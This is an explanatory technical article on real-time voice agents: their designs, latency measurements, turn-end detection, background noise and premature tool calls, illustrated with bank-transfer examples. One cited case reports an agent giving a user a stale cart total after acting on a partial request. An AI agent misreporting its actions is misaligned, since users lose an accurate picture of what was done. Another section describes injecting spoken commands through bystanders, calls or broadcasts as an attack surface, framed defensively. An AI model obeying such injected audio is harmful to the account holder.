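# Latency and background audio as attack surfaces and failure sources in real-time voice agents

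## How a real-time voice agent works

A real-time voice agent is a system that takes in live speech, replies in speech within about a second, and can use other software to look something up or carry out a task. Businesses use voice agents to take restaurant bookings and answer customer-service calls, and consumer assistants such as ChatGPT Voice are also voice agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as voice and dictation.

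Voice agents are prone to error because they must interpret speech quickly, sometimes before the speaker has finished or had second thoughts, and because their microphones pick up other sounds in the room along with the user's voice. Either condition can cause a wrong action by accident, and an attacker can exploit either one. The agent's design determines where these errors and attacks can occur. This section uses the example of a bank customer who says "Send two hundred euros to Anna", pauses, and adds "on Friday".

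### From sound to turns

A microphone converts air pressure into a stream of numbers, and software cuts that stream into short pieces called audio frames. Moshi, a research model that Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues introduced in *Moshi* (2024), uses frames of 80 milliseconds (ms), or 12.5 frames a second. Saying "Send two hundred euros to Anna" takes about two seconds, or about 25 frames. The model has to finish its computation for each frame before the next one arrives. *Context Spanning* (2026), a paper on feeding outside information into Moshi during a conversation, reports that this computation takes about 35 ms for the unmodified model. It takes 86 ms when the model must also process an inserted block of context 600 frames long, which exceeds the 80 ms limit.

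Voice activity detection determines, moment by moment, whether the audio contains speech, but not who is talking or to whom. Endpointing determines whether the user has finished a turn. The simplest method starts a timer when speech stops and ends the turn if the silence lasts long enough. *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), from Twilio, which sells communications infrastructure, puts most default timers at around 500 ms and describes newer detectors that also use intonation and wording. A shorter wait makes the agent respond faster but cut people off more often. If the timer runs out during the pause after "Anna", the agent has an order that seems complete and plausible but lacks the date.

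The microphone picks up the agent's own voice from the loudspeaker, and echo cancellation reduces this echo. The device has a copy of the signal it is playing, so the canceller can estimate how the loudspeaker and the room delay and distort that signal, then subtract the estimated echo from the microphone's input. Microsoft lists echo cancellation and noise reduction among the built-in features of its Voice Live interface for developers. Some echo usually remains, and an agent can mistake it for barge-in, where the user starts to speak while the agent is still talking. The agent should usually stop for a real barge-in, but leftover echo can make it fall silent unnecessarily. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a detection method that targets this error.

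### Three designs

In a cascade, separate models handle the request one after another. A speech recogniser turns the customer's words into text, a language model composes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Twilio breaks down the delay for a plain cascade as of November 2025:

- The customer's audio needs 40 ms to reach the edge of the provider's network, plus 30 ms of buffering and 25 ms of decoding.
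- Recognition, including the decision that the turn is over, takes 350 ms.
- The language model needs 375 ms to begin its output, and the synthesiser 100 ms to produce its first sound.
- Short hops between services, another buffer and the trip back bring the total to about 1.1 seconds.

These are a vendor's median targets for a first launch, and they exclude tool calls. The 350 ms target for recognition is shorter than the 500 ms of silence that a simple timer waits for by default, so meeting it requires a shorter timer or a better detector.

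To move the money, the language model has to issue a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and fills in its parameters. Here it names a transfer function and gives an amount of 200, a payee and perhaps a date. The bank's software then executes or refuses the request. Xu and colleagues separate these stages because choosing a tool doesn't run it, and running it doesn't prove that the account changed as the customer wished. They also distinguish the end of speech from a "commitment boundary", after which stored data, a plan or an executable request depends on the current interpretation of what the customer said. The two need not coincide, since an agent can wait after the customer stops talking or start preparing the transfer while the customer is still saying "Anna".

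A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one model that takes in and produces audio. It keeps the tone and pacing that a transcript drops, and it answers sooner. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode had this design, but turn boundaries remained a bottleneck. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a tiny separate model, the turn detector, still had to detect the end of the turn before the much larger model could begin. OpenAI's developer guide, *Building Voice Agents*, describes the same arrangement, in which voice activity detection determines by default when the user has started or stopped speaking and when the model should respond. OpenAI acknowledges that Advanced Voice Mode could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

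A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi processes two parallel streams of audio codes, one for the user's sound and one for its own, and produces output continuously, even if that output is silence, so it needs no explicit turns. Défossez and colleagues wanted to remove turns partly because overlapping speech accounts for 10 to 20 percent of spoken time, and a system that assumes one speaker at a time handles overlap badly. Moshi also predicts the text of its own speech just ahead of the sound, which improves the quality of what it says.

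In July 2026, OpenAI brought the full-duplex design to a mass audience with GPT-Live, the model that now powers ChatGPT Voice. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It hands questions that need a web search, longer reasoning or more complex work to a background model (GPT-5.5 at launch) while it keeps the conversation going. Uberti and Malkani describe two separate paths. The fast path carries audio between the user's device and the voice model, and every frame has to arrive on schedule. Delegated work and tools run on the other path, so a slow bank server delays its own answer without making the voice stutter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the voice models have broad access to tools only through the models they delegate to.

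Outside developers gained access to GPT-Live-1 in September. They can choose the background model, such as GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, and can turn on turn detection for software that still depends on explicit turns (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). An updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). OpenAI says the update recognises letters and digits more reliably, which matters for account numbers and amounts.

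The bank transfer takes more steps in this design. GPT-Live delegates the task during or after the customer's sentence, and OpenAI's developer guide to delegation describes two ways to handle it. A background model that OpenAI hosts can receive the conversation's context and issue the tool call. Alternatively, the bank's own application can run the background work. In that case, the application receives a notice with an identifier and a time stamp but not the customer's words, so it has to reconstruct the request from transcript fragments that may contain mistakes. Either way, the application must check permissions and any required confirmation before it runs the bank's own tools. GPT-Live then paraphrases the result aloud.

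According to the documentation of Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, GPT-Live stops speaking when the customer talks over it, but its background work keeps running and the application has to cancel that separately. Developers of cascades have to do similar cleanup. Twilio's instructions for recovering when the system ends a turn too early include clearing the outgoing audio, stopping the language model's output and cancelling any open tool requests.

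In ChatGPT, Uberti and Malkani explain, the text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The system keeps a speculative version for the screen and a final one for the record. Xu and colleagues describe a general trade-off in cascades, which accumulate delay and lose information between stages but produce intermediate outputs that make errors easier to locate than in an integrated model.

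### What "latency" measures

Published latency figures for voice agents often measure different intervals, even for the same model. Défossez and colleagues report that Moshi has a theoretical latency of 160 ms, the length of two frames, and a latency of 200 ms in practice. *AV-Dialog* (2025), a paper on a dialogue model that takes in video as well as sound, gives Moshi's latency as about 80 ms. The 80 ms figure covers only one frame, the chunk of audio that Moshi processes at a time, and its length does not vary with hardware. The table lists four intervals that are all called latency.

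| Interval | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chunk | Sound enters the model | The earliest output that can reflect it | Moshi: 80 ms (*AV-Dialog*); 160 ms in theory, 200 ms in practice (Défossez and colleagues) |
| First audio | Text reaches the synthesiser | Its first sound | 100 ms target (Twilio) |
| End of speech to reply | The user's last word | The agent's first audible sound | 1,115 ms target at the user's ear, 885 ms within the platform (Twilio) |
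| Microphone to action | The request reaches the microphone | The bank's records change | 770 ms on average for a background model's answer alone (*Context Spanning*) |

Moshi's 200 ms and Twilio's 1,115 ms measure different things, so they don't show that Moshi is more than five times as fast. Twilio's figure includes the phone or internet connection, several buffers and the wait for the end of the turn, while Moshi's is closer to the minimum time the model needs to react. A model that can react within 200 ms may still be right to stay silent for two seconds while the customer thinks. Leaving the voice network out of the measurement lowers Twilio's own figure for the same agent by 230 ms.

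The difference between replying and acting matters more for safety. OpenAI disclosed no latency measurements at the July launch, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In its September release, OpenAI measured how quickly the agent starts its reply after the user finishes a turn. A full-duplex agent can score well on that measure by quickly saying "let me check" while the transfer is still seconds away. A long delay before the agent acts can be useful, because it lets the agent hear "on Friday" before it moves the money.

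Designers usually compare voice agents with human conversation, but they often quote its timing loosely. The standard source is Tanya Stivers and colleagues' *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), which timed responses to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The most common gap was 0 ms and the median was 100 ms, as quoted from the study in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*. Medians for single languages ranged from 0 ms in English and Japanese to 300 ms in Danish and Lao. The mean was 208 ms according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review that draws on the study, but Défossez and colleagues cite the same study for an average of 230 ms. A more recent study of 24 languages found an average of 59 ms, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*.

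A gap of 0 ms means that the answer began the instant the question ended. Negative gaps, where the two overlap, also occur. People respond this quickly by predicting the end of the sentence and preparing their answer in advance, because waiting for silence and then reacting would take too long. An agent with a 500 ms silence timer cannot match them however fast its models run, and an agent that predicts the end of the sentence may predict it wrongly.

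### How loud is the background?

The signal-to-noise ratio expresses how much stronger the wanted speech is than all the other sound at the microphone. In decibels (dB), it is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (P_speech / P_noise)

where P_speech and P_noise are the average power of the speech and of everything else. Suppose the customer's voice reaches the phone at 60 dB and a television in the same room reaches it at 50 dB. The ratio is then 10 dB, which means that the voice carries ten times the power of the television. At 0 dB the two would be equally strong, and a negative value means that the background dominates. Distance has a large effect: if the customer moves twice as far from the phone, the voice drops by about 6 dB in open space and the ratio falls to 4 dB, although nobody has touched the television.

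The signal-to-noise ratio is a limited measure of risk. A fan and a newsreader can both produce a ratio of 10 dB, but only the newsreader says words that an agent could mistake for a command. Because the ratio is an average, it can also hide a short, loud sound that covers a word such as "Friday".

### Accidents and attackers

A failure source is a condition that produces errors without any adversary, while an attack surface is a part of the system that an adversary can reach and exploit. The same sound can be involved in either. If a character in a television drama says "yes, send it" while a bank's agent is waiting for a confirmation, the television is a failure source. If somebody produces an advertisement to trigger that response, the agent's open microphone is an attack surface. An error rate measured over ordinary household noise therefore estimates how often accidents happen, but it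 sets no upper limit on an attacker's success, because the attacker can search for the rare sound that works.

Sometimes the attacker is the user, such as a bank customer who tries to talk the agent into revealing somebody else's balance. This attacker controls the entire input, can retry as often as the service allows, and may be able to feed in a prepared audio file without playing it through a loudspeaker. The potential victims are the bank and its other customers.

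A third party, by contrast, targets the user, has no authority to give the agent orders, and has to get a sound into a conversation that belongs to somebody else. How hard that is depends on where the third party sits:

- **In the room**, a visitor or a hidden loudspeaker can follow the conversation and choose the moment, but the sound competes with the user's voice and loses strength with distance.
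- **On the line**, another participant in the call, or a recording that someone plays into it, may arrive in the same channel as the user and at a similar volume.
- **In a broadcast**, a television programme or online video can reach a great many agents at once, though its maker cannot adapt it to any one conversation.

OpenAI says that GPT-Live is better at focusing on the user's voice when there is traffic or conversation nearby. This claim is about distraction, and doesn't establish whether the agent would reject an order from a bystander who deliberately tries to pass it off as the user's. The permission check in the bank's application may not help much in that case. If it checks only which account is logged in, it will attribute the order to the customer regardless of who spoke.

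## Deciding when the speaker has finished

A silence timer that waits for a fixed time, T, cuts off anyone who pauses for longer and delays every reply by at least T. T has to exceed the longest mid-sentence pause to prevent interruptions, but it has to be a few hundred milliseconds to keep the conversation brisk. No value does both, because people often pause for longer within a turn than between turns. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that, in recorded speech, the median hesitation lasted 1.39 seconds and the median silence at turn boundaries lasted 0.83 seconds.

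*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, found that the median pause within a turn was only 0.5 s, but a timer had to wait 1.38 s at every turn end to interrupt no more than 10 percent of those pauses.

### A dictated account number

Suppose the bank customer reads out an account number as "four four one", "nine oh two", "seven three five eight", pausing for 0.7 s after each of the first two groups. A 0.5 s timer ends the turn before the second group begins, so the agent has only the first three digits. At Twilio's targets for the language model and the synthesiser, the agent takes another 475 ms to start speaking, so its reply ("That number looks too short") starts about 0.3 s into the second group.

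A 1 s timer is long enough to cover both pauses, but it also adds a full second of silence after "yes", "no" and "the second one". Over a call with 20 customer turns, that is 10 s more waiting than with the 0.5 s timer. It also still splits the number if the customer has to turn the bank card over to find the rest.

Li and Shi tested this case with recordings of ten-digit phone numbers, spoken in groups of three, three and four. The 0.5 s timer ended the turn too early an average of 2.00 times per number, once for each gap. The average was 0.74 for the 1 s timer and 0.16 for their own model, which takes the digits into account.

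### Measuring the trade-off

Researchers score an endpointing method by subtracting the time the speaker stopped from the time the system declared the end. A positive result is a delay and a negative one is an early cutoff. *Streaming Endpointer for Spoken Dialogue using Neural Audio Codecs and Label-Delayed Training* (Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reports the median delay, the 90th-percentile delay (one turn in ten is slower than this) and the share of user turns cut off early. The delay figures exclude early cutoffs, so a system cannot improve its median by interrupting people.

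The 90th percentile matters because a detector can be quick most of the time and very slow otherwise, and a median would not show the slow cases. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played the same recorded lines to GPT-Live and to cascades built with two toolkits, Pipecat and LiveKit. LiveKit's detector usually took 578 ms to end a turn, but in 31.2 percent of responses it classified the turn as unfinished and waited for its maximum of 2.5 s.

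A fourth figure is the share of missed ends, where the system makes no decision before a deadline. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) leaves unanswered turns out of its latency figure, whereas *TurnFSM for Full-Duplex Dialogue System* (2026) counts each timeout as 2 s in its overall mean. An agent that fails to answer a tenth of its users' turns could look fast on the first benchmark and slow on the second. Li and Shi count an end as missed if the decision comes more than 1.5 s late, so a 2 s timer scores close to zero even though it eventually ends the turn.

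Error rates per pause also understate how often a detector interrupts a turn. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.1 pauses of at least 400 ms per turn in its call-centre data. A detector that interrupts 10 percent of pauses would cut off about 19 percent of turns with two pauses, assuming that the errors are independent.

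Most newer detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 and end the turn when the score crosses a threshold. A higher threshold requires more evidence, usually a longer silence. With one of Udupa and colleagues' detectors, early cutoffs fell from 6.28 to 4.76 percent of turns when the median delay rose from 120 to 160 ms and the 90th percentile delay rose from 560 to 600 ms. If the threshold is too high, the scores for some real endings never reach it, and those endings become missed ends.

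Researchers disagree about which error is worse. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model* (2026) treats a missed end as more harmful than an occasional false one. Sharon and colleagues take the opposite view, counting any decision more than 50 ms early as a false alarm and setting no limit on lateness. Their view fits the account number example better, because a late reply makes the customer wait a second or two, while an early one can lose seven digits.

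### Detectors that use meaning

A common improvement on the timer is to run a model after a short silence to score how likely it is that the speaker has finished. If the score is high enough, the agent answers at once. Otherwise, it waits until a longer timer runs out. The model may use the sound of the speech, the words or both.

*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems on 116 English conversations between voice actors. The table shows seven of the systems. The end of a turn counts as caught if the system decided that the speaker had finished between 0.25 s before the end and 3 s after it.

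| System | Ends caught | Mid-turn pauses taken for an end | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Server VAD (silence only) | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD (also uses meaning) | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 (scores the sound of the turn so far) | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| Kyutai (detector inside a speech recogniser) | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1,007 ms |
| Voice activity projection (forecasts who will speak next) | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
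| Gemini 3.1 Live (full conversational model) | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi (full-duplex model) | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

The two OpenAI modes differ only in how they decide that a turn is over. The silence-based mode mistakes half of mid-turn pauses for endings. The meaning-based mode almost never does, but it fails to detect 70 percent of real endings within three seconds. Voice activity projection balances these two errors best among the systems in the table. In the same recordings, people who took over smoothly began to speak a median of 151 ms before the other person had finished, and no system came near that without many false alarms.

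It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the words. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) trained the same small detector on every combination of sound, transcript and prosody (here, pitch, voicing and the length of the silence). They tested it on 5,000 turns from customer calls. Sound and prosody together did best, with 7.8 percent false alarms, 5.2 percent missed ends and a median delay of 400 ms. Adding the transcript cut the median delay by 40 ms but raised false alarms to 10.7 percent. With the transcript alone, the detector triggered too early in 74.8 percent of turns. The median turn lasted 10 to 11 s, long enough for several complete sentences, each of which could look like the end of the turn.

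Li and Shi, by contrast, credit their results to a model that recognises whether the words form a complete thought. The two findings are compatible because the designs use words differently. In *Less can be More*, the transcript feeds into the score at every moment, so a complete sentence makes the detector more likely to end the turn. Li and Shi's model requires both a complete thought and a silence, so an incomplete phrase prevents the turn from ending. Sharon and colleagues themselves suggest using a language model this way, to stop the detector from ending a turn when the sentence is unfinished. The gain may be small, since in the Turkish study a detector that scores the text saved only about 0.09 s compared with a plain timer at the same interruption rate.

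Training data can matter more than the choice of input. In the study of speech genre, Sharon and colleagues trained one detector on 10,000 turns from conversations between people, and an identical one on 10,000 single utterances addressed to machines. On a separate set of conversations, the detector trained on conversations gave false alarms in 6.6 percent of turns, compared with 44.7 percent for the one trained on utterances to machines. The latter's training data contained fewer mid-turn pauses, so it classified hesitations as endings. It also had a shorter median delay, 260 ms against 400 ms, so a test that measured only speed would favor it.

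### End-of-turn markers in the transcript

Li and Shi put the decision inside the speech recogniser, a design they call turn-aware streaming recognition. After each half-second of audio, the model extends the transcript and may add a special marker to signal to the rest of the system that the turn is over. The training examples contain the marker only if the words so far are complete and at least 0.3 s of silence has followed. Many sentences appear twice in the training examples, once followed by silence and once not, so the model cannot learn to rely on the words alone.

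On recorded meetings, this model caught 97 percent of turn ends with a median delay of 0.39 s and 0.3 false endings per minute of speech. A 1 s timer caught just as many, but with a median delay of 1.15 s and 1.4 false endings per minute. When Li and Shi made their model wait for one more half-second piece before acting, the false endings disappeared and the delay rose to 0.89 s.

Li and Shi attribute the result to the labels. Their earlier training clips stopped at the last word, which trained the model to end turns before any silence. One early version produced 89 false endings per minute of speech on continuous audio. Another seemed broken because it caught only 10 percent of endings in the old test clips, but it caught all of them when they added one second of silence to each clip. A detector's published accuracy can therefore depend on where the test recordings end.

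Dictation needed separate training. A version trained only on conversation treated each group of digits as a finished thought and ended the turn 4.96 times per phone number, more than twice as often as the 0.5 s timer. Adding training examples of partial numbers labelled as unfinished reduced this to the 0.16 reported above. However, the model had learned a ten-digit pattern, so it ended the turn after the tenth digit of 16-digit card numbers. It also treats most one- and two-word utterances as incomplete to avoid reacting to backchannels, so it may not respond promptly to "Stop!". The version that handles both dictation and conversation produced 0.97 false endings per minute on the meeting recordings, about three times as many as the version specialised for conversation.

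*X2-Turn* (2026), another model that transcribes and tracks turns together, waits for a short run of idle frames after classifying a turn as complete. The wait makes it speak less often during pauses, but it misses more of its turns in English and responds slightly later.

### Predicting the next speech, or the end itself

*Next-Turn* (Tsoi, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how long it will be until the user speaks again. The target is zero while the user is talking, the remaining silence during a pause, and a fixed maximum of 2 s after the last word. Dividing the estimate by 2 s gives a score. In the account-number example, 0.2 s into the first pause, the target is 0.5 s, which gives a score of 0.25, well below a threshold of 0.8. After the final "eight", the target score is 1. The targets come from the timing of the speech, so nobody has to label which sentences are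 complete.

The best version was trained both on this task and on the usual one of predicting whether the utterance had ended, but it used only the latter prediction when running. The extra task still helped, reducing early interruptions from 9.6 percent of utterances to 5.0 percent. Tsoi and colleagues then let the model wait for up to three more pieces of audio, 160 ms each, before it decided. This reduced early interruptions to 1.2 percent but raised the mean delay from 371 to 742 ms. Better prediction improved the trade-off between interruptions and delay but did not eliminate it.

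Silence timers of 320, 480 and 640 ms interrupted 60.0, 45.7 and 27.0 percent of the same utterances. The test set is deliberately difficult, and about a quarter of its 1,185 Chinese utterances contain four or more pauses. Smart Turn v3.2 interrupted 64.5 percent of the utterances in this set, although the closely related version in *TurnBench* mistook only 4.7 percent of pauses for endings. The two benchmarks differ in language, unit of counting and tuning. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the threshold on sample conversations, while Tsoi and colleagues used the detector as released. A developer therefore cannot assume that an error rate from one benchmark will hold on another, and still less on a bank's phone line.

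Endpoint anticipation starts the agent's work before the user has finished. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, trained a model to predict from sound alone that a turn will end within a chosen time, up to 2.56 s ahead. When it predicts an ending, the system takes these steps:

1. The language model writes the first few words of a reply from the partial transcript.
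2. The synthesiser turns them into audio, which the system stores without playing.
3. If an ordinary endpointing detector confirms the end in time, the agent plays the stored audio and continues the reply using the full transcript.
4. If the user keeps talking, the system discards the audio at the next predicted ending.

In a cascade called Unmute, this method reduced average latency from 1,195 to 690 ms. It also wasted computation, because premature predictions reached 28.4 percent of the maximum number possible. The method worked better on task-oriented calls than on open conversation, where the end of a turn is harder to predict.

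A wrong prediction here does not cause an interruption, because the ordinary detector still controls when the agent speaks. Popoca Moran and colleagues observed a similar safeguard in Pipecat. Its detector split the caller's lines 513 times in 77 calls, but the toolkit joined the pieces before answering, and the two voices overlapped only once. LiveKit, which waits for a longer minimum silence, split lines 43 times. An early decision does little harm if the system can still reverse it, which is harder once a tool call has run.

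### How background sound shifts the decision

Background sound can cause endpointing to happen too late or too early. If the customer has finished the account number but a voice from a television reaches the microphone every 0.8 s, a 1 s timer never runs out, and the agent stays silent until some longer limit applies. If a bus passes during the dictation and masks the first 0.4 s of "nine oh two", the detector registers 1.1 s of silence instead of 0.7 s, and the same timer ends the turn while the customer is speaking.

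Changing the detector's sensitivity reduces one error but increases the other. A simple detector counts sound above a loudness threshold as speech. Raising the threshold excludes more of the television but also more quiet syllables, which often come at the ends of words. A trained detector can learn to ignore an engine, but to ignore a television voice it must also distinguish between speakers. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model* addresses this with primary-speaker segmentation, which separates the main speaker from other voices.

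Detectors that use meaning have further weaknesses. If noise hides the final "eight", a model that expects ten digits may keep waiting for a digit the customer has already said. If the recogniser transcribes the television, its words can make a finished request look unfinished, or the reverse. Some of Li and Shi's earlier models also produced about 1.9 false markers per second of silence. Li and Shi blocked these with a gate that stops transcription when the input is quiet, but background sound can open the gate in a noisy room. Training on silent examples addresses the problem more directly. In one comparison without the gate, it reduced false markers on silence from 1,458 to 8.

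The benchmark results above come mostly from favourable conditions. Jiang and colleagues recorded their speakers in separate soundproof booths, and Li and Shi used close-talking microphones, so error rates would probably be higher in a kitchen or a car. Sharon and colleagues suggest that transcripts might help more in noise, where the sound is less reliable, but they tested only ordinary telephone speech.

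### Without a separate detector

GPT-Live chooses between speaking and listening without waiting for a separate detector, but it still has to interpret the silence after "four four one". If it starts speaking too soon, it can hear the next digits and stop. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of conversational timing.

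A model that can listen while it speaks can still time its replies badly. Udupa and colleagues (2025) found that Moshi began to answer before the end of 46.5 percent of users' queries. They then connected an external detector that kept Moshi silent while the user was speaking and prompted it to reply at the end of the turn. Early cutoffs fell to 21.2 percent, and the median delay fell from more than 1.6 s to 412 ms. Moshi's low false-alarm rate in *TurnBench* is weak evidence of good timing, because the model gradually fell silent over long sessions and so also missed most of the real endings.

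Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the latency of the newer GPT-Live model from the listener's side. OpenAI publishes a turn-taking latency of about 0.8 s, and the model's own timestamps gave the same median, but the caller waited a median of 2.4 s. Most of the difference, about 1.4 s, came from the network and OpenAI's service and hardly varied between responses. The customer can begin the next group of digits during that delay, so a reply that was well timed when the model produced it may still overlap the customer's speech when it arrives.

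The two voices overlapped 26 times in GPT-Live's 77 calls. In 22 cases, GPT-Live paused mid-answer, and the test program, which waited for 2 s of silence, treated the pause as the end of the answer and played the caller's next line. Only four overlaps remain, but the number of times GPT-Live itself misjudged a pause in the caller's speech is unknown because the service does not expose those decisions. Its internal detection also cannot be adjusted, so a bank cannot make it wait through longer silences when callers read out account numbers.

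Turn boundaries also matter outside the live conversation. According to Uberti and Malkani, parts of ChatGPT's analytics and safety systems still depend on messages, which ChatGPT revises as more speech arrives. If the server finalises a message too early, it fragments the history, and if it waits too long, it delays every feature that depends on the transcript. Even if the voice model waits correctly through both pauses in the account number, another part of the system may still receive the number in pieces.

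## Acting on unfinished or outdated requests

A voice agent that starts a tool call too early can transfer money before the customer has finished the sentence. Developers still have a reason to start calls early, because otherwise the tool's running time is added to the wait for the customer's turn to end.

### Why agents act before the user has finished

An agent that waits for the end of the turn must then interpret the request, choose a tool, fill in its parameters, place the call and wait for the result. *Heard Enough to Act* (2026), a paper on early tool calls, points out that these delays add up because none of the steps overlaps with the user's speech. In the Spanish phone negotiations, Popoca Moran and colleagues found that a tool call delayed the reply by 0.9 to 1.1 s in all three systems, more than any difference between the systems.

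Saying "let me check" covers this delay but doesn't shorten it. To shorten it, the agent has to work while the user is still talking, which many requests allow. In one test recording from *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks to track an order and then explains that it should arrive soon. The paper's system started the lookup about 8 s into the 16 s recording. SHANKS, an earlier research system that reasons while listening, completes more than half of its tool calls before the user finishes, according to *Heard Enough to Act*. Commercial models also call tools early, at rates from 10.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime to 41.6 percent for Grok, xAI's voice model, in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

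Slow tools can still cause trouble after the customer's turn has ended. While a bank's server processes a transfer, the agent keeps talking and listening, and the customer may change the request. The agent has to track what is still running and which later steps depend on it. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in text-only agents by giving 19 models two or three tasks at once and delaying the tool results. The best model, GPT-4.1, fully completed 38.06 percent of the combined tasks. Performance fell especially when a model continued a task before receiving the result it needed, so better speech recognition alone would not solve the problem.

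### A transfer that changes halfway

Suppose that a bank customer wants to move money out of a joint account and speaks as follows:

- From 0.0 to 1.6 s, the customer says "Move 500 to savings".
- From 1.6 to 2.3 s, the customer is silent.
- From 2.3 to 3.2 s, the customer says "no, to checking".

In this example, the recogniser's text runs 0.3 s behind the voice, and the language model takes 0.4 s to write a tool call. The bank takes 1 s to make the transfer, and the agent can cancel it until it completes. Two of the designs in the table draft the call early but hold it until a silence timer runs out, then take another 0.1 s to confirm the draft.

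| Design | Call sent | Transfer complete | Account credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the partial transcript | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | Savings |
| 0.5 s timer, continues its work when speech resumes | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | Savings |
| 0.5 s timer, drops its work when speech resumes | 4.1 s | 5.1 s | Checking |
| 1 s timer | 4.6 s | 5.6 s | Checking |
| Drafts early, releases after a 0.5 s timer | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | Savings |
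| Drafts early, releases after a 1 s timer | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | Checking |

In the first design, the word "no" reaches the model at about 2.8 s, while the transfer is still running. "Checking" reaches it at 3.5 s, 0.2 s after the money has moved. An agent that cancels on "no" would therefore stop the transfer in time, but one that waits to hear the new account would not.

The third design succeeds only because the customer resumes 0.2 s before the call would have gone out. If the customer took 1.5 s to notice the mistake, all six designs would send the call to savings, and only a cancellation could stop it.

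A wrong transfer can also lead to a second one. If the agent has already closed the turn, the correction "no, to checking" arrives as a new turn. An agent that treats it as a new transfer request moves another 500, so 1,000 leaves the joint account.

### The faults and the evidence for them

Lin and colleagues describe a recording in which a caller asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 acted on partial input, calling its tool 2.27 s before the caller finished, with Rome as the destination. A cascade made its call 1.79 s after the caller finished and still used Rome. Its speech recogniser, Whisper, had finalised the original request before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the change. Delaying the tool call does not help if an earlier stage has already finalised the text.

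A correction can also arrive after the agent has acted. Zhang and colleagues documented a case with Heartbeat Thinking in which their system put a $99.99 coffee maker in a shopping cart before it had heard the customer's full $50 budget. It then found a $40 product and announced that it had added the cheaper one, but gave the old cart total. The corrected search had not undone the earlier action. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from interruptions, includes corrections such as "Actually wait, use my work email instead". A good agent accepts the new value and carries on, but if a tool has already used the old value, the agent must also repair the result. Xu and colleagues describe this as comparing the actual outcome with the intended one, then recovering or compensating for any mismatch. Money moved to the user's own savings is easier to recover than money sent to a stranger.

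A third fault is that the agent stops speaking but does not cancel the action, as can happen with GPT-Live's background work. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes another voice model that also separates speech from tasks. An interruption stops the current reply, but cancelling a task requires an explicit control event and confirmation from the software that runs it. This separation is useful when a customer interrupts to ask about opening hours but still wants the transfer. However, a customer who says "stop" and hears the agent fall silent may assume that the transfer has stopped too. The unwanted transfer is an inference from the documented design.

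A voice agent that acts without replying may cause duplicate actions. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of Lin and colleagues' 100 recordings, but it had called tools in 86 percent of those cases. A customer who requests a transfer and hears nothing will probably ask again, and the agent may then make a second transfer. This risk is inferred, because the test used fixed recordings and could not show whether people repeat their requests.

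Ordinary safeguards against duplicates may not work when a customer repeats a request aloud. Software that resends a request after a network fault can attach the same identifier, so the bank's server discards the copy. But for a spoken repeat, the model may write a new call with a new identifier. Zhang and colleagues instruct their model not to repeat a pending or completed call with the same name and parameters. A bank that applied this rule across a whole conversation would also block a customer who wants to send 500 twice, so the agent would need to ask whether the repeat is intentional.

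The last fault occurs when a user agrees to something without having heard all of what the agent generated. A server can generate speech much faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so the agent's record of the conversation may contain sentences that the user has not heard. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who hears "I can book 10am" and says "OK". By then, the agent has generated a change to 2 p.m. that the user has not heard, and it books 2 p.m.

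The booking is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues tested the underlying confusion in 108 cases where a simulated user interrupted a spoken list with requests such as "Tell me more about this one". A baseline that cancelled the rest of its speech but did not correct its record referred to the right item in 25.0 percent of cases. PACE tracks how much audio the user's device has played and, after an interruption, replays up to 5 s of that audio to the model, followed by the user's new words. With this method, the model referred to the right item in 96.3 percent of cases.

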